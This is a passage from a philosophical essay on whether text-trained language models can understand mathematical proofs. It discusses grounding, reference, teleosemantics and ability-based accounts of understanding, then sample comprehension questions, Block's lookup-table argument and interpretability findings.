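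One of Bender and Koller's own examples supports the same point. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it what a program outputs, and then asking it to run one. They call this absurdly unfair because the code doesn't specify how to execute it. Colleagues objected that some of the code consists of unit tests, which pair an input with the output a program should return. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, as a partial form of grounding, if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

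Mathematical writing is full of statements that work like unit tests. "3 + 5 = 8" gives an input and an output, and so does every worked example in a textbook. A model can learn from them through ordinary next-token training, which penalises it for giving "8" a low probability after "3 + 5 =". So by Bender and Koller's own standard, text offers some grounding for "plus" that it does not offer for "coconut".

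"Norm" is further from such examples, but it works like "zebra" in Harnad's example. Its formula, a² + b², uses only whole numbers, multiplication and addition. If those simpler terms are grounded, "norm" inherits their grounding.

### Meaning as a role in inference

Inferentialists go further and hold that a word's meaning consists in the inferences people may draw with it. The mathematical term "group" fits their view well. By definition, every group has an identity, a member that changes nothing when combined with another, as adding 0 leaves a number unchanged. A group can have only one identity. Suppose e and f are both identities. Combining e with f gives f, because e changes nothing, and it also gives e, because f changes nothing. So e and f are the same. Somebody who can reason like this about groups in general, and recognise new examples of them, seems to know what "group" means,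 and everything they used can be put in text.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that this theory of meaning suits language models in general, since they have contact with the world only through the people who wrote their training text or gave feedback on their answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that inference is not enough for most words, because a learner could build any number of internally consistent networks of inferences and would need something else to pick out the one that fits the actual world. They make an exception for logical words such as "and" and "or", whose role in inference may be all the meaning they have. Mathematical words fall somewhere between these and words for physical objects, such as "coconut", and the dispute is over how much of their meaning comes from inference.

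One reason for placing them nearer to "coconut" is that children learn "five" by counting on their fingers. A person who could derive theorems about 5 but couldn't tell whether there were five cups on the table would be missing something about the number. Diagrams seem to matter too. If a + bi is the point a steps across and b steps up, then by Pythagoras's theorem its norm is the square of its distance from the starting point. Because norms multiply, multiplying by 2 + i stretches every distance by √5. A reader who sees this has an idea of the norm that is missing from the algebra.

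Counting is a weaker objection than it looks. The octopus can't hold a coconut, but he can count messages. If an islander types "I'll say hello three times: hello hello hello", he has three things in front of him, just as a child with three cups does. Text contains instances of "three", and of every other number small enough to count to, whereas it contains no coconuts. (Models read tokens and not letters, so they have poorer access to some of these instances than a human reader has.)

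There is also some evidence about spatial words, from an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters and showed models a few examples of how words like "left" and "north" applied to them. The largest model, GPT-3, could extend the words to new grids, including rotated ones. Many current models also take images. A text-only system still can't look at a table and count the cups, which is a real gap in its ability to apply numbers, but it's hard to see how that would stop it from understanding a proof that norms multiply.

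A more technical objection concerns which numbers the words refer to. Harnad remarks that mathematicians of opposed philosophical schools agree that manipulating symbols does not capture their intended interpretation. Suppose we add a new symbol c to the usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers, along with infinitely many new axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. A proof of a contradiction would have finitely many lines, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms. But no finite set of them leads to a contradiction, because c could be a large ordinary number. The whole collection is therefore consistent, and every consistent collection of first-order axioms has an interpretation. In this interpretation, c is a "number" greater than every ordinary number, yet all the usual axioms and their theorems still hold. So however many theorems a language model proved from these axioms,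 its proofs would not show that it meant the ordinary numbers.

But the same is true of a mathematician's proofs. She can't rule out c by counting, because she will never count far enough. Philosophers who study rule-following raise a similar difficulty about people. Perhaps something does fix which numbers people mean, but nobody has shown that a text-trained model lacks it, so this objection gives no reason to treat people and models differently.

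### Borrowing meaning from other people

A text-trained model's words might refer to things even if the model could not work out what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the reader to imagine that ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a logic student, sends a friend the same sentence. Luke has made a false statement about Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, while the ants have made no statement.

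Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. According to externalists such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, it refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain of use that goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same false sentence might stand at the end of the same chain. The words in its training data have that history whether or not the model can discover it. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them, and they leave that question open.

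Tracing a word's reference back through a chain of use works better for "Peano" than for "7". Peano could cause people to talk about him, but numbers don't cause anything, so no such chain leads back to 7. The history of a word like "group" leads back to people who gave definitions and examples, which leaves open how those people meant something by it.

Putnam's other idea, *deference*, suits mathematics better. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they still mean elm when they say "elm", because they use the word for whatever the experts use it for. Similarly, a pupil who thinks that 1 is prime has a false belief about primes, rather than a new meaning for "prime" that makes her belief true. According to Kim, the philosopher Emma Borg argued in 2025 that a model's output similarly has genuine content because it belongs to a practice of communication that is already meaningful.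 On this view, a model that calls 1 prime is mistaken, and one that explains the norm proof has really stated it.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words mean something only if the right sort of intentions lie behind them, that models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that deference does not make up for the lack. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very minimal, since small children use words successfully without any thoughts about reference or speech communities. They also describe Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber except for a screen that shows him text and sends what he thinks of writing. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he meant it. Izzy is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody could learn meaning through text alone, but he is a weaker stand-in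 for a model. Readers may be confident that he means it because he is human and presumably wants to get out.

Deference and causal chains provide what is best described as derived intentionality. Borg herself distinguishes the content she has in mind from original intentionality. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about whether the words refer, and say that whether the *model* refers to anything is a separate question. The words in a textbook also refer, although the textbook doesn't understand them.

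Behaviour has little bearing on whether a model's words refer. On a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, people who knew no chemistry could talk exactly as people on Earth once did but refer to something else. Bad behaviour needn't prevent reference either. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that even n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, can produce words that refer derivatively, through the texts they came from. If so, a model's "norm" could refer to norms even if everything it wrote about them was wrong. Good behaviour might help to show that a model takes part in a speech community, which is roughly how Mandelkern and Linzen use it. But an examiner will learn almost nothing about a model's understanding from the fact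 that its words refer.

### What training selects for

A third proposal is to look for original intentionality inside the network. According to *teleosemantics*, the content of an internal state depends on what evolution, learning or training selected that state to do. For example, natural selection preserved some nerve cells in the visual cortex because they fire when an edge is in view. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is in view. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything.

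Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to language models. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, perhaps very indirectly, and that selection favoured the state for carrying that information. The first condition is easier to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that experiments that read off facts about the world from a network's activity provide strong evidence that the network meets it. But a match between a network's states and the structure of some subject is easy to find, because with enough states to choose from, a match with almost anything exists. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that a match alone is insufficient, but concludes that text-trained models may well represent the world.

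So the case depends on what training selects for. Suppose that, on reading "(2 + i)(3 + 2i)", a network goes into a state that varies with the norm of the product, here 65. The state could be about the number or about what people tend to write after such expressions. Next-token training preserves the state only if it helps the network predict the next symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) concluded that this predictive function lies within language and seems unfit to give states a content beyond it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the same view, holding that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together.

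Mathematics may be an exception. People mostly write 65 as the product of 5 and 13 because the norms of arithmetic require it. For a product that nobody has written down before, an internal state that tracks those norms will predict the text better than one that tracks phrases. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept that prediction alone can be enough in domains with strict formal rules, giving board games as an example.

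False statements are the awkward cases. Many people have written online that 0.999… is less than 1, although the two are equal. Predicting this popular mistake lowers a model's loss, so next-token training selects for tracking numbers only where the writers were right, and for tracking the writers where they were wrong. One could compare the model to edge-detecting cells, which a painted edge can fool without changing what they represent. The comparison fails because responding to painted edges did not help our ancestors to survive, whereas training rewards the model for predicting the mistake.

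Coelho Mollo and Millière say that post-training changes this, because raters reward true answers, so success depends on how the world is. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that post-training only redirects the model towards what people believe. The objection seems correct for raters. If all of them thought that 0.999… was less than 1, they would reward the model for agreeing.

This argument is much weaker against reinforcement learning on checked answers. If the checking program compares the model's answer with a key that somebody wrote, the model will learn the mistakes in the key. But if the program calculates the answer, or if a proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem, and nobody needs to have formed one. People chose the axioms and wrote the checker, but they do not decide what follows from the axioms.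 A teleosemanticist could hardly want a better case of selection for mathematical facts. However, the proofs Lean accepts also hold under unintended interpretations, such as the one with c. A model trained this way has therefore learned to track mathematical structure, and whether that amounts to tracking numbers depends on whether numbers are anything more than their place in the structure.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that such later stages matter much. He argues that techniques for adjusting a model's output leave its internal representations mostly unchanged, and that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without these techniques. If the state that tracks norms already existed after pretraining, a reward for right answers may seem to come too late to give it new content. On the theory, however, preserving a useful state also counts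 as selection, which oddly implies that a state could acquire its content while hardly changing.

If the theory is right, the content is original, because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the output. That developers choose the rewards need not change this, since a sheepdog's perception of sheep is its own even though breeders choose which dogs have puppies. The drawback is that the conditions for having content become rather easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content does not amount to having a mind or understanding language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their solution altogether and maintains that only organisms achieve grounding, by encountering a world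 they have a stake in.

No exam could settle whether a model has this kind of content. A network with the same weights, assembled by accident, would give the same explanation of the norm proof, but according to teleosemantics its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. Behavioural tests can still help with the narrower question of what a trained model's states track. An examiner can ask about products that no one has written down, or about points on which popular opinion is wrong, and check whether the answers match the mathematics or popular opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that even then, the contents may not match human concepts. A state could play the role of the norm in every exam problem and still track something slightly different.

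## The view that understanding a proof is a set of abilities

Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most readers of a proof want to check every step and also to know why the steps come in that order. While the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice", they do not think they have understood. The French mathematicians who wrote together as Bourbaki made much the same point in 1950, saying that someone who has only verified the deductions still lacks "a clear insight into the ideas" that led to them. *Understanding in Mathematics*, by the philosophers Hamami and Morris (2024), quotes both passages.

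Lean is very good at the checking that Poincaré thought insufficient. Searle would say that a person who understands the norm proof has something Lean lacks, a mind with the right causal powers. A teleosemanticist might say that the person has internal states with the right history. An examiner can observe neither in an exam. Another answer is that the person can do more with the proof than Lean can. If understanding the proof consists only of such abilities, a good enough exam tests for it directly.

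### What someone who understands can do

Avigad gave this answer in 2008 and restated it in 2026. The earlier paper, which Hamami and Morris quote at length, lists eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof:

- answering a sceptic, by filling in details and justifying steps;
- giving an overview;
- restating the proof in more abstract or less abstract terms;
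- telling the key or new points from the routine ones;
- motivating the proof, which means explaining why a step was the natural one to take;
- giving examples of what the proof describes;
- finding where the proof uses each hypothesis, and perhaps what goes wrong without it;
- seeing the proof as a relative of another, such as a simpler one that it generalises;
- generalising the theorem, or finding what survives under weaker hypotheses;
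- calculating a quantity, or describing an object, that the theorem guarantees to exist;
- drawing a diagram of the proof, or connecting the proof with one.

The list of abilities is incomplete, since it ends with "and so on", and nobody needs all eleven to understand a proof. For example, someone who never draws a diagram may understand the norm proof perfectly well.

Avigad describes understanding in terms of abilities because of what makes mathematics hard. Every point in a proof has a huge number of possible next steps, such as introducing an object or recalling a theorem, and most of them lead nowhere. A person can know the definitions and theorems without knowing which to use, and Avigad takes understanding to be what guides these choices.

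He also appeals to how people explain what they mean. If a teacher says a student understands complex analysis and a colleague asks what that means, the teacher will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems she can apply. People describe historical progress in a similar way. Number theorists say that Riemann's introduction of the complex zeta function made it possible for Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Riemann had defined the function and derived some of its properties, and other people could then do things they couldn't do before.

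This is good evidence about how people use the word, but the teacher's answer can be read in two ways. Solving the problems may be what the teacher means by "understands", or it may be the teacher's evidence for something else, as a fever is a doctor's evidence for an infection. Avigad reads such answers the first way and claims that a theory of mathematical understanding has nothing to explain beyond the abilities, while Searle would read them the second way.

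Because Avigad thinks only the abilities matter, he sets aside how they come about. Cognitive scientists can explain how brains produce them, and computer scientists can explain how algorithms and neural networks do. He allows that a community of mathematicians can have them too. It would follow that a language model with these abilities understands the norm proof, and so does the roomful of paper on which someone computes the same model by hand.

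Avigad's account describes more than outward behaviour, although defining understanding as a set of abilities may suggest otherwise. Cognitive scientists distinguish accounts that describe a capacity by its outward effects from accounts of the mental states behind those effects, and he places his own nearer to the latter. He takes an ability to be a specification of a method or a family of methods, and methods rely on other methods. Adding 478 and 256, for example, requires the ability to add single digits and to keep track of columns. Specifying an ability therefore means describing, in outline, how it is put together, but not whether it is carried out by neurons or transistors.

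This structure shows up in people's mistakes. A child who believes that 8 + 6 is 13 will get 478 + 256 wrong, along with every other sum that involves adding 8 and 6, and may get all the rest right. A child who copies from a neighbour will make mistakes with no such pattern, or with the neighbour's pattern. So an examiner who asks enough questions can learn something about how an ability is built, as well as whether the child has it.

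Avigad writes that understanding a proof involves being able to discover it and others like it. This seems too strong, because many students who understand the norm proof would never have found it.

### Reconstructing the plan

Hamami and Morris set a weaker requirement: a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to reconstruct the plan behind it. They take the notion of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends to build a house breaks this intention into more specific ones, such as digging the foundations, and then breaks those down further. In a proof, every intention is an intention to show one thing from others. The plan is a tree with the theorem at the top and single inferences at the ends of the branches, which the prover can carry out directly.

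The tree for the norm proof has three branches at the top: showing that the sums of two squares are exactly the norms, showing that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and inferring that xy is a sum of two squares. The second branch divides again because it requires showing that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates.

To reconstruct the plan, the reader has to recover the tree and work out for herself why someone with a given intention would choose those particular steps to fulfil it. For example, one good reason to bring in a square root of −1 when studying a² + b² is that the sum then factors into (a + bi)(a − bi), and it is easier to say something about a product of two numbers when each of them is already a product.

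The expansion proof also has a plan, which makes its use of 2abcd less arbitrary than it looks. The goal is a sum of two squares, and the second line is a sum of four: (ac)², (bd)², (ad)² and (bc)². Anyone who has learned to complete the square might try to merge these in pairs. Adding −2abcd turns the first pair into a single square, +2abcd does the same for the second, and the two corrections cancel. A student who sees this has reconstructed the whole plan, so Hamami and Morris should say that she understands the proof. She may still wonder why sums of two squares behave so conveniently, because the plan doesn't explain why the corrections cancel. On this account, then, someone can understand a proof without understanding why its theorem is true.

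Hamami and Morris apply their account to a proof that is easy to check but hard to understand. James McKay published it in 1959. It shows that if a prime p divides the number of members of a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p, where 1 is the group's identity. McKay considers all lists of p members whose product is 1, then counts these lists in two ways. Each step is simple, but a reader can verify them all and still have no idea why anyone would think of such lists.

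The remedy is to look at the case p = 2, which McKay sketched in his introduction. In the multiplication table of a group with an even number of members, the identity appears exactly once in each row, so it appears an even number of times altogether. If it appears where row a meets column b, it also appears where row b meets column a, so its appearances off the diagonal come in pairs. That leaves an even number on the diagonal, one for each solution of x² = 1. In the group of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, for example, four of the six identities lie on the diagonal. For general p, McKay's proof uses lists of p members instead of pairs (a, b), and rotates a list instead of swapping a with b. A reader who has seen the case p = 2 can work out for herself why the proof starts as it does.

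The example supports the account, since the reader understands the proof once they have the missing reason. It also shows that a reader can fail to understand one specific part of a proof while understanding others. McKay's puzzled reader understands the lower branches of the tree but not the first division at the top. The plan's order is the opposite of the order in which a verifier works, because the last inference in the written proof belongs to the first stage of the plan.

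Hamami and Morris consider their account compatible with Avigad's, since they describe the process of coming to understand a proof and he describes the resulting state. They trace five of his eleven abilities to the proof's plan: giving an overview, picking out key points, motivating steps, locating hypotheses and seeing parallels. They assign answering sceptics and generalising to verification, and the other four to general mathematical skill. Generalising seems misplaced under verification, because a student has to know what the norm proof relies on to see that it also works for a² + 2b², and a line-by-line check doesn't require that knowledge.

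A reader can sometimes reconstruct a plan from a proof even if its author never had one. Some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs anticipate methods from group theory, so later mathematicians could find plans in them that Euler and Gauss could not have thought of. Hamami and Morris treat the output of language models in the same way. Their example is a short proof by NaturalProver, a 2022 system, that the size of a sum of complex numbers is never more than the sum of their sizes. They presume that no planning went into the proof, but a person can understand it by reading it as if its author had planned it. If so, finding a sensible plan in a model's proof is only weak evidence that the model had one. An examiner who wants to know whether it did has to ask the model about the plan.

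### Seven kinds of question

Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, remark that university students usually have to write proofs in exams, and comparatively rarely have to answer questions about a proof they have read. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out a scheme for writing such questions, extending an earlier one for school geometry. Three of its seven kinds of question are local, and are about what the terms mean, what logical status a statement has, and what justifies a claim. The other four are about the proof as a whole: its main idea, its division into parts, the use of its method elsewhere, and its application to examples.

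Turning this scheme into a good test takes several rounds of revision. A project listed in Grantome, a database of research grants, aimed to write and validate tests on three proofs for students new to proving. The researchers first put open-ended questions to a small group of mathematics students in interviews, then used the answers to write the next version.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, wrote a test with two questions of each kind about a variant of Euclid's proof, which shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. A total score would mean little if the seven kinds of question measured unrelated things, so they analysed the scores of 76 students statistically and found that a single underlying factor was enough to account for them. Scores on the two halves of the test also agreed fairly well (a reliability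 of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect). Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, also argues that proof comprehension has a single dimension in the early undergraduate years, drawing on tasks that included written summaries of a proof.

There is weak evidence that these abilities can vary separately. In another study, students who read proofs laid out in levels, with the main ideas at the top, summarised the key ideas better than readers of ordinary proofs but did slightly worse on other questions, though the second difference was not statistically significant. On the whole, a teacher can expect an undergraduate who summarises a proof well to answer the other questions decently. But this finding about undergraduates doesn't show that anything with some of these abilities must have the others.

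### Students who explain proofs to themselves

Hodds and colleagues used their test to find out whether students understand proofs better if they learn to explain them to themselves. They randomly assigned 38 of 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University to the training. These students spent about twenty minutes with slides containing instructions to explain each line using earlier lines or things they already knew, and a warning that paraphrasing a line, or remarking "OK, I understand", is not explaining it. The other 38 spent nearly as long reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Then everyone studied the proof, commented aloud on each line and took the test with the proof still in view.

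The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, and the others 14.2. The difference is almost one standard deviation, which is very large for such a short intervention. The trained students also gave about twice as many comments that the researchers classed as real explanations, 11.5 against 5.8.

In a second experiment, students read silently while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements, with usable recordings from 28 students. Those with the training scored 7.56 out of 10, against 5.56 for the rest. Their eyes rested longer on each spot (301 milliseconds against 276), which psychologists take as a sign of mental effort, and moved between lines more often. An earlier study had found the same difference between mathematicians and students. In a third experiment, 107 first-year students in ordinary calculus lectures spent 15 minutes with a booklet on either self-explanation or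 time management. The benefit of the self-explanation booklet was smaller, at 0.41 standard deviations, but most of it remained when students were tested on a different proof 20 days later (0.35).

Students were assigned to the training at random, so the training caused the improvement. It improved both explanations and test scores, which gives some support to teachers who take a good explanation as a sign of comprehension. Both groups in the first experiment talked through the proof, but the trained students more often supplied reasons that the text had left out, so teachers can listen for such reasons. The experiments can't show that explaining itself raised the scores, because the training may have made students read more carefully, which could have improved their explanations and their scores separately.

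*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that links a written proof to a Lean version, so that readers can run the proof on numbers they choose and see which step fails when a hypothesis is false. In a study with 16 participants, those who used the system gave more correct and more detailed answers to comprehension questions than those who had the proof and a chatbot. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that understanding a proof consists in being able to work with it.

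### A test on the norm proof

A short exam on the norm proof, with one question of each kind, could go as follows.

1. Meaning of terms: what is the norm of 3 − 2i? It is 3² + (−2)² = 13. A student who answers 5 has squared −2i, which gives −4, and added that to 9. She may be able to recite that every norm is a sum of two squares, but she doesn't know which squares.

2. Logical status: does the proof show that if xy is a sum of two squares, then x and y are too? It does not, and this converse is false. The number 9 = 3² + 0² is a sum of two squares, and 9 = 3 × 3, but 3 is not a sum of two squares. A student who says yes may have followed every line without keeping track of what the proof assumes and what it concludes. A very good student could add where the reversed argument breaks down. Although 9 is the norm of 3, no Gaussian integer has norm 3, so there is nothing for the two factors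 to be norms of.

3. Justification: why is αβ · α′β′ equal to αα′ · ββ′? The order of the factors makes no difference when one multiplies complex numbers. A student who answers "by the definition of the norm" has noticed what the step is for and mistaken that for the reason why it is allowed.

4. Main idea: what is the proof's idea, in a sentence or two without symbols? A good answer is that sums of two squares are the norms of Gaussian integers, and that norms multiply. "It multiplies two numbers by their conjugates and rearranges" is true, but a student who stops there has seen the steps and missed the point of them.

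5. Division into parts: could the expansion proof replace any part of the norm proof? It could replace the argument that norms multiply, because (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² is that very statement, written out. A student who sees this knows that the conjugates are there to show that norms multiply and that the final step doesn't depend on how one shows it. A student who sees no connection has probably learned the two proofs as separate texts.

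6. Transfer: does the method extend to numbers of the form x² + 2y², and to sums of three squares? It extends to the first, with a square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². It does not extend to three squares. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but 15 is not. A student who gets both halves right and can say why knows what the proof depends on.

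7. Examples: how does the proof yield two ways of writing 85 = 5 × 17 as a sum of two squares? Multiplying 2 + i by 4 + i gives 7 + 6i, and multiplying it by 4 − i gives 9 + 2i, so 85 = 7² + 6² = 9² + 2². A student who finds these by trying squares until some fit has shown that she understands the theorem, but not that she can use the proof. The examiner should therefore ask for the working.

The transfer question has two halves because a student can answer the first just by swapping symbols. She can write √−2 wherever the proof has i, find that everything looks right and say yes. The same habit would lead her to say yes, wrongly, to three squares. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues saw this danger in their own example, the proof about primes of the form 4k + 3, which builds a number M = 4p₂…pₙ + 3 from a supposedly complete list of such primes. One question on the test that Hodds and colleagues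 used asks what M should be in a proof about primes of the form 6k + 5. A student can get this right by changing the 4 to a 6 and the 3 to a 5, without knowing what M is for. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest that examiners also ask why a choice of M works, or offer a bad choice and ask why the proof fails.

For three squares, a good answer explains that the norm proof needs a way to multiply triples of whole numbers so that their norms also multiply. No choice of symbols can provide one, because the product of a triple of norm 3 and a triple of norm 5 would have norm 15, and no triple of whole numbers has that norm.

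If a student first saw the norm proof last week and can answer all these questions in her own words, most teachers would readily say she understands it. The exam covers most of Avigad's list, though it requires no diagram. It tests her grasp of the plan less thoroughly, because it has no question about why one would think of using Gaussian integers. An examiner who follows Hamami and Morris would add that question.

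### Passing without understanding

The strongest objection to this view is that a student with a good memory can fake an ability on any finite test by learning the answers. In 1994, Moore interviewed 16 students of mathematics and mathematics education. Two were graduate students, and all had evidently passed many exams. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) reports that all 16 said they had relied on memorising proofs because they had not understood what a proof was or how to write one.

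A longer exam doesn't remove the difficulty, because a machine like Block's could still look up all the right answers in a large enough table. An ability extends to questions that nobody has asked, and a finite run of right answers doesn't guarantee that the next one will be right.

An ability theorist can reply, first, that this is an objection to exams and not to the account. The student who has memorised the answers doesn't understand because she lacks the ability, and the examiner has failed to detect this. The examiner could test for the ability better by asking a wider range of questions and more new ones, because memorising becomes hopeless as the questions become broader and newer.

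Suppose the examiner may ask for the product of any a + bi and c + di, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers from 1 to 1000. A student who relied on memory would need to memorise a trillion answers, but the one-line rule (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i gives all of them.

The examiner can also ask a new question, such as why the proof gives two ways of writing 85 as a sum of two squares but only one way of writing 10 = 5 × 2. Multiplying 2 + i by 1 + i gives 1 + 3i, and multiplying it by the conjugate 1 − i gives 3 − i, so the squares are 1 and 9 both times. This happens because 1 − i is 1 + i multiplied by −i, so replacing one by the other also multiplies the result by −i. That swaps the result's two parts and changes a sign, which leaves the same two squares. Someone who understands the proof has a fair chance of working this out, but having memorised seven answers would not help.

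The ability theorist concludes that a mimic who could answer whatever the examiner asked next would need methods for answering new questions, and that having those methods is having the ability. On this view, a person who imitates multiplication well enough to get every product right, for numbers that nobody chose in advance, is multiplying.

This reply is convincing about abilities, but it won't persuade Searle, who would grant that the mimic has every ability on the list and still deny that she understands. It does make the pure memoriser look unimportant in practice, since nobody could prepare answers to every question about even one short proof. The more realistic worry is a patchwork of shortcuts that give right answers to the questions people usually ask and wrong answers elsewhere. A broad test exposes the patchwork only if the examiner happens to ask questions on which the shortcuts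 fail. Whether a question is new also depends on what the candidate has already seen. A teacher knows roughly what her students have read, but it is much harder to know what a model has seen when it was trained on trillions of tokens.

Avigad's account also leaves it unclear whether an enormous table that did contain every answer would understand the norm proof. If it doesn't matter at all how a system comes by its abilities, the table would. But if abilities are specifications of methods that call on other methods, the table lacks them. Changing its entry for 8 + 6 would leave every longer sum as it was, whereas the child who thinks that 8 + 6 is 13 gets the longer sums wrong as well. The second reading fits better with Avigad's refusal to equate abilities with outward behaviour, but an examiner who adopts it has to care about how a system arrives at its answers, at least in outline, and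 not only about whether they are right.

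## The view that the inner process decides

If an enormous table of stored answers would not understand the norm proof, however good the answers, then understanding depends on more than giving good answers. Ned Block built an argument on this judgement in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defending *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The opposing view is that being intelligent, at least in conversation, is just being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

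Block's counterexample is a machine with a very long tape. Its programmers list every string of sentences that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one person's sentences make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

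Block compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators who learn this will stop thinking of him as a genius. But in a footnote Block adds that the machine is unintelligent because all it does is search a list, not because it echoes other people. If the same tape had come into being by a cosmic accident, there would be nobody to echo, and the machine would be just as unintelligent. Language models learned to write from human text, and a student's explanation of the norm proof also echoes her textbook. On Block's view, that alone doesn't count against the model or the student.

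He also doesn't require minds to work as ours do, since it would be chauvinism to call clever Martians unintelligent because their psychology was different. His argument excludes one kind of process and leaves open which others are good enough. He says his machine lacks "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what that is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, reveals that it lacks intelligence. One obvious sign would be its ignorance of anything that happened after the programmers finished the tape. Block's answer is that Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know about recent events either. The point hardly matters in an exam on the norm proof, which doesn't require knowledge of recent events.

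### What a model could store

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He thought this didn't weaken his argument, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible machine can refute. But the size of the table matters a great deal to an examiner testing an actual language model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of 100 tokens, which is the length of a short paragraph. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ sensible paragraphs. A very large model has perhaps 10¹² weights, which leaves about 10¹⁸ sensible paragraphs for every weight. So no language model is literally Block's table.

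A model with a thousand stored phrases could produce 10²⁰ different texts by using a template with ten gaps and a hundred phrases for each gap. Block suggested a machine that needed less storage, combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". The count therefore rules out pure storage but not a patchwork of memorised passages, templates and shortcuts. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it does.

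### Three kinds of inner structure

The field of *mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out a network's internal computations from its weights and activity. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the field's findings to define three kinds of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and each kind involves a different sort of connection.

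A model has *conceptual understanding* of something if a single internal state, called a feature, connects the many ways that thing can appear in its input. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and the further the activity lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, which makes them hard to find. One way to find them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the layer's activity as a combination of a few features.

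Researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to texts in several languages and to photographs, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. The feature also affects what the model writes: when the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A similar feature for norms would respond to a² + b², to αα′ and to "the square of the distance from the origin". Beckmann and Queloz warn that researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses.

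*State-of-the-world understanding* requires the model to link features into facts and, in the more demanding version, to update them as the situation changes. The main evidence is the Othello network that Kim cites. In Othello, a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

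Li and colleagues trained the network, a small GPT, only on such lists. They withheld every game that began with the move C5, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in those games. They then trained probes, which are separate small networks, to read the state of each square from the main network's activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But simple linear probes did badly, so the more powerful probes may have been working out the state of the board themselves rather than reading it from the main network.

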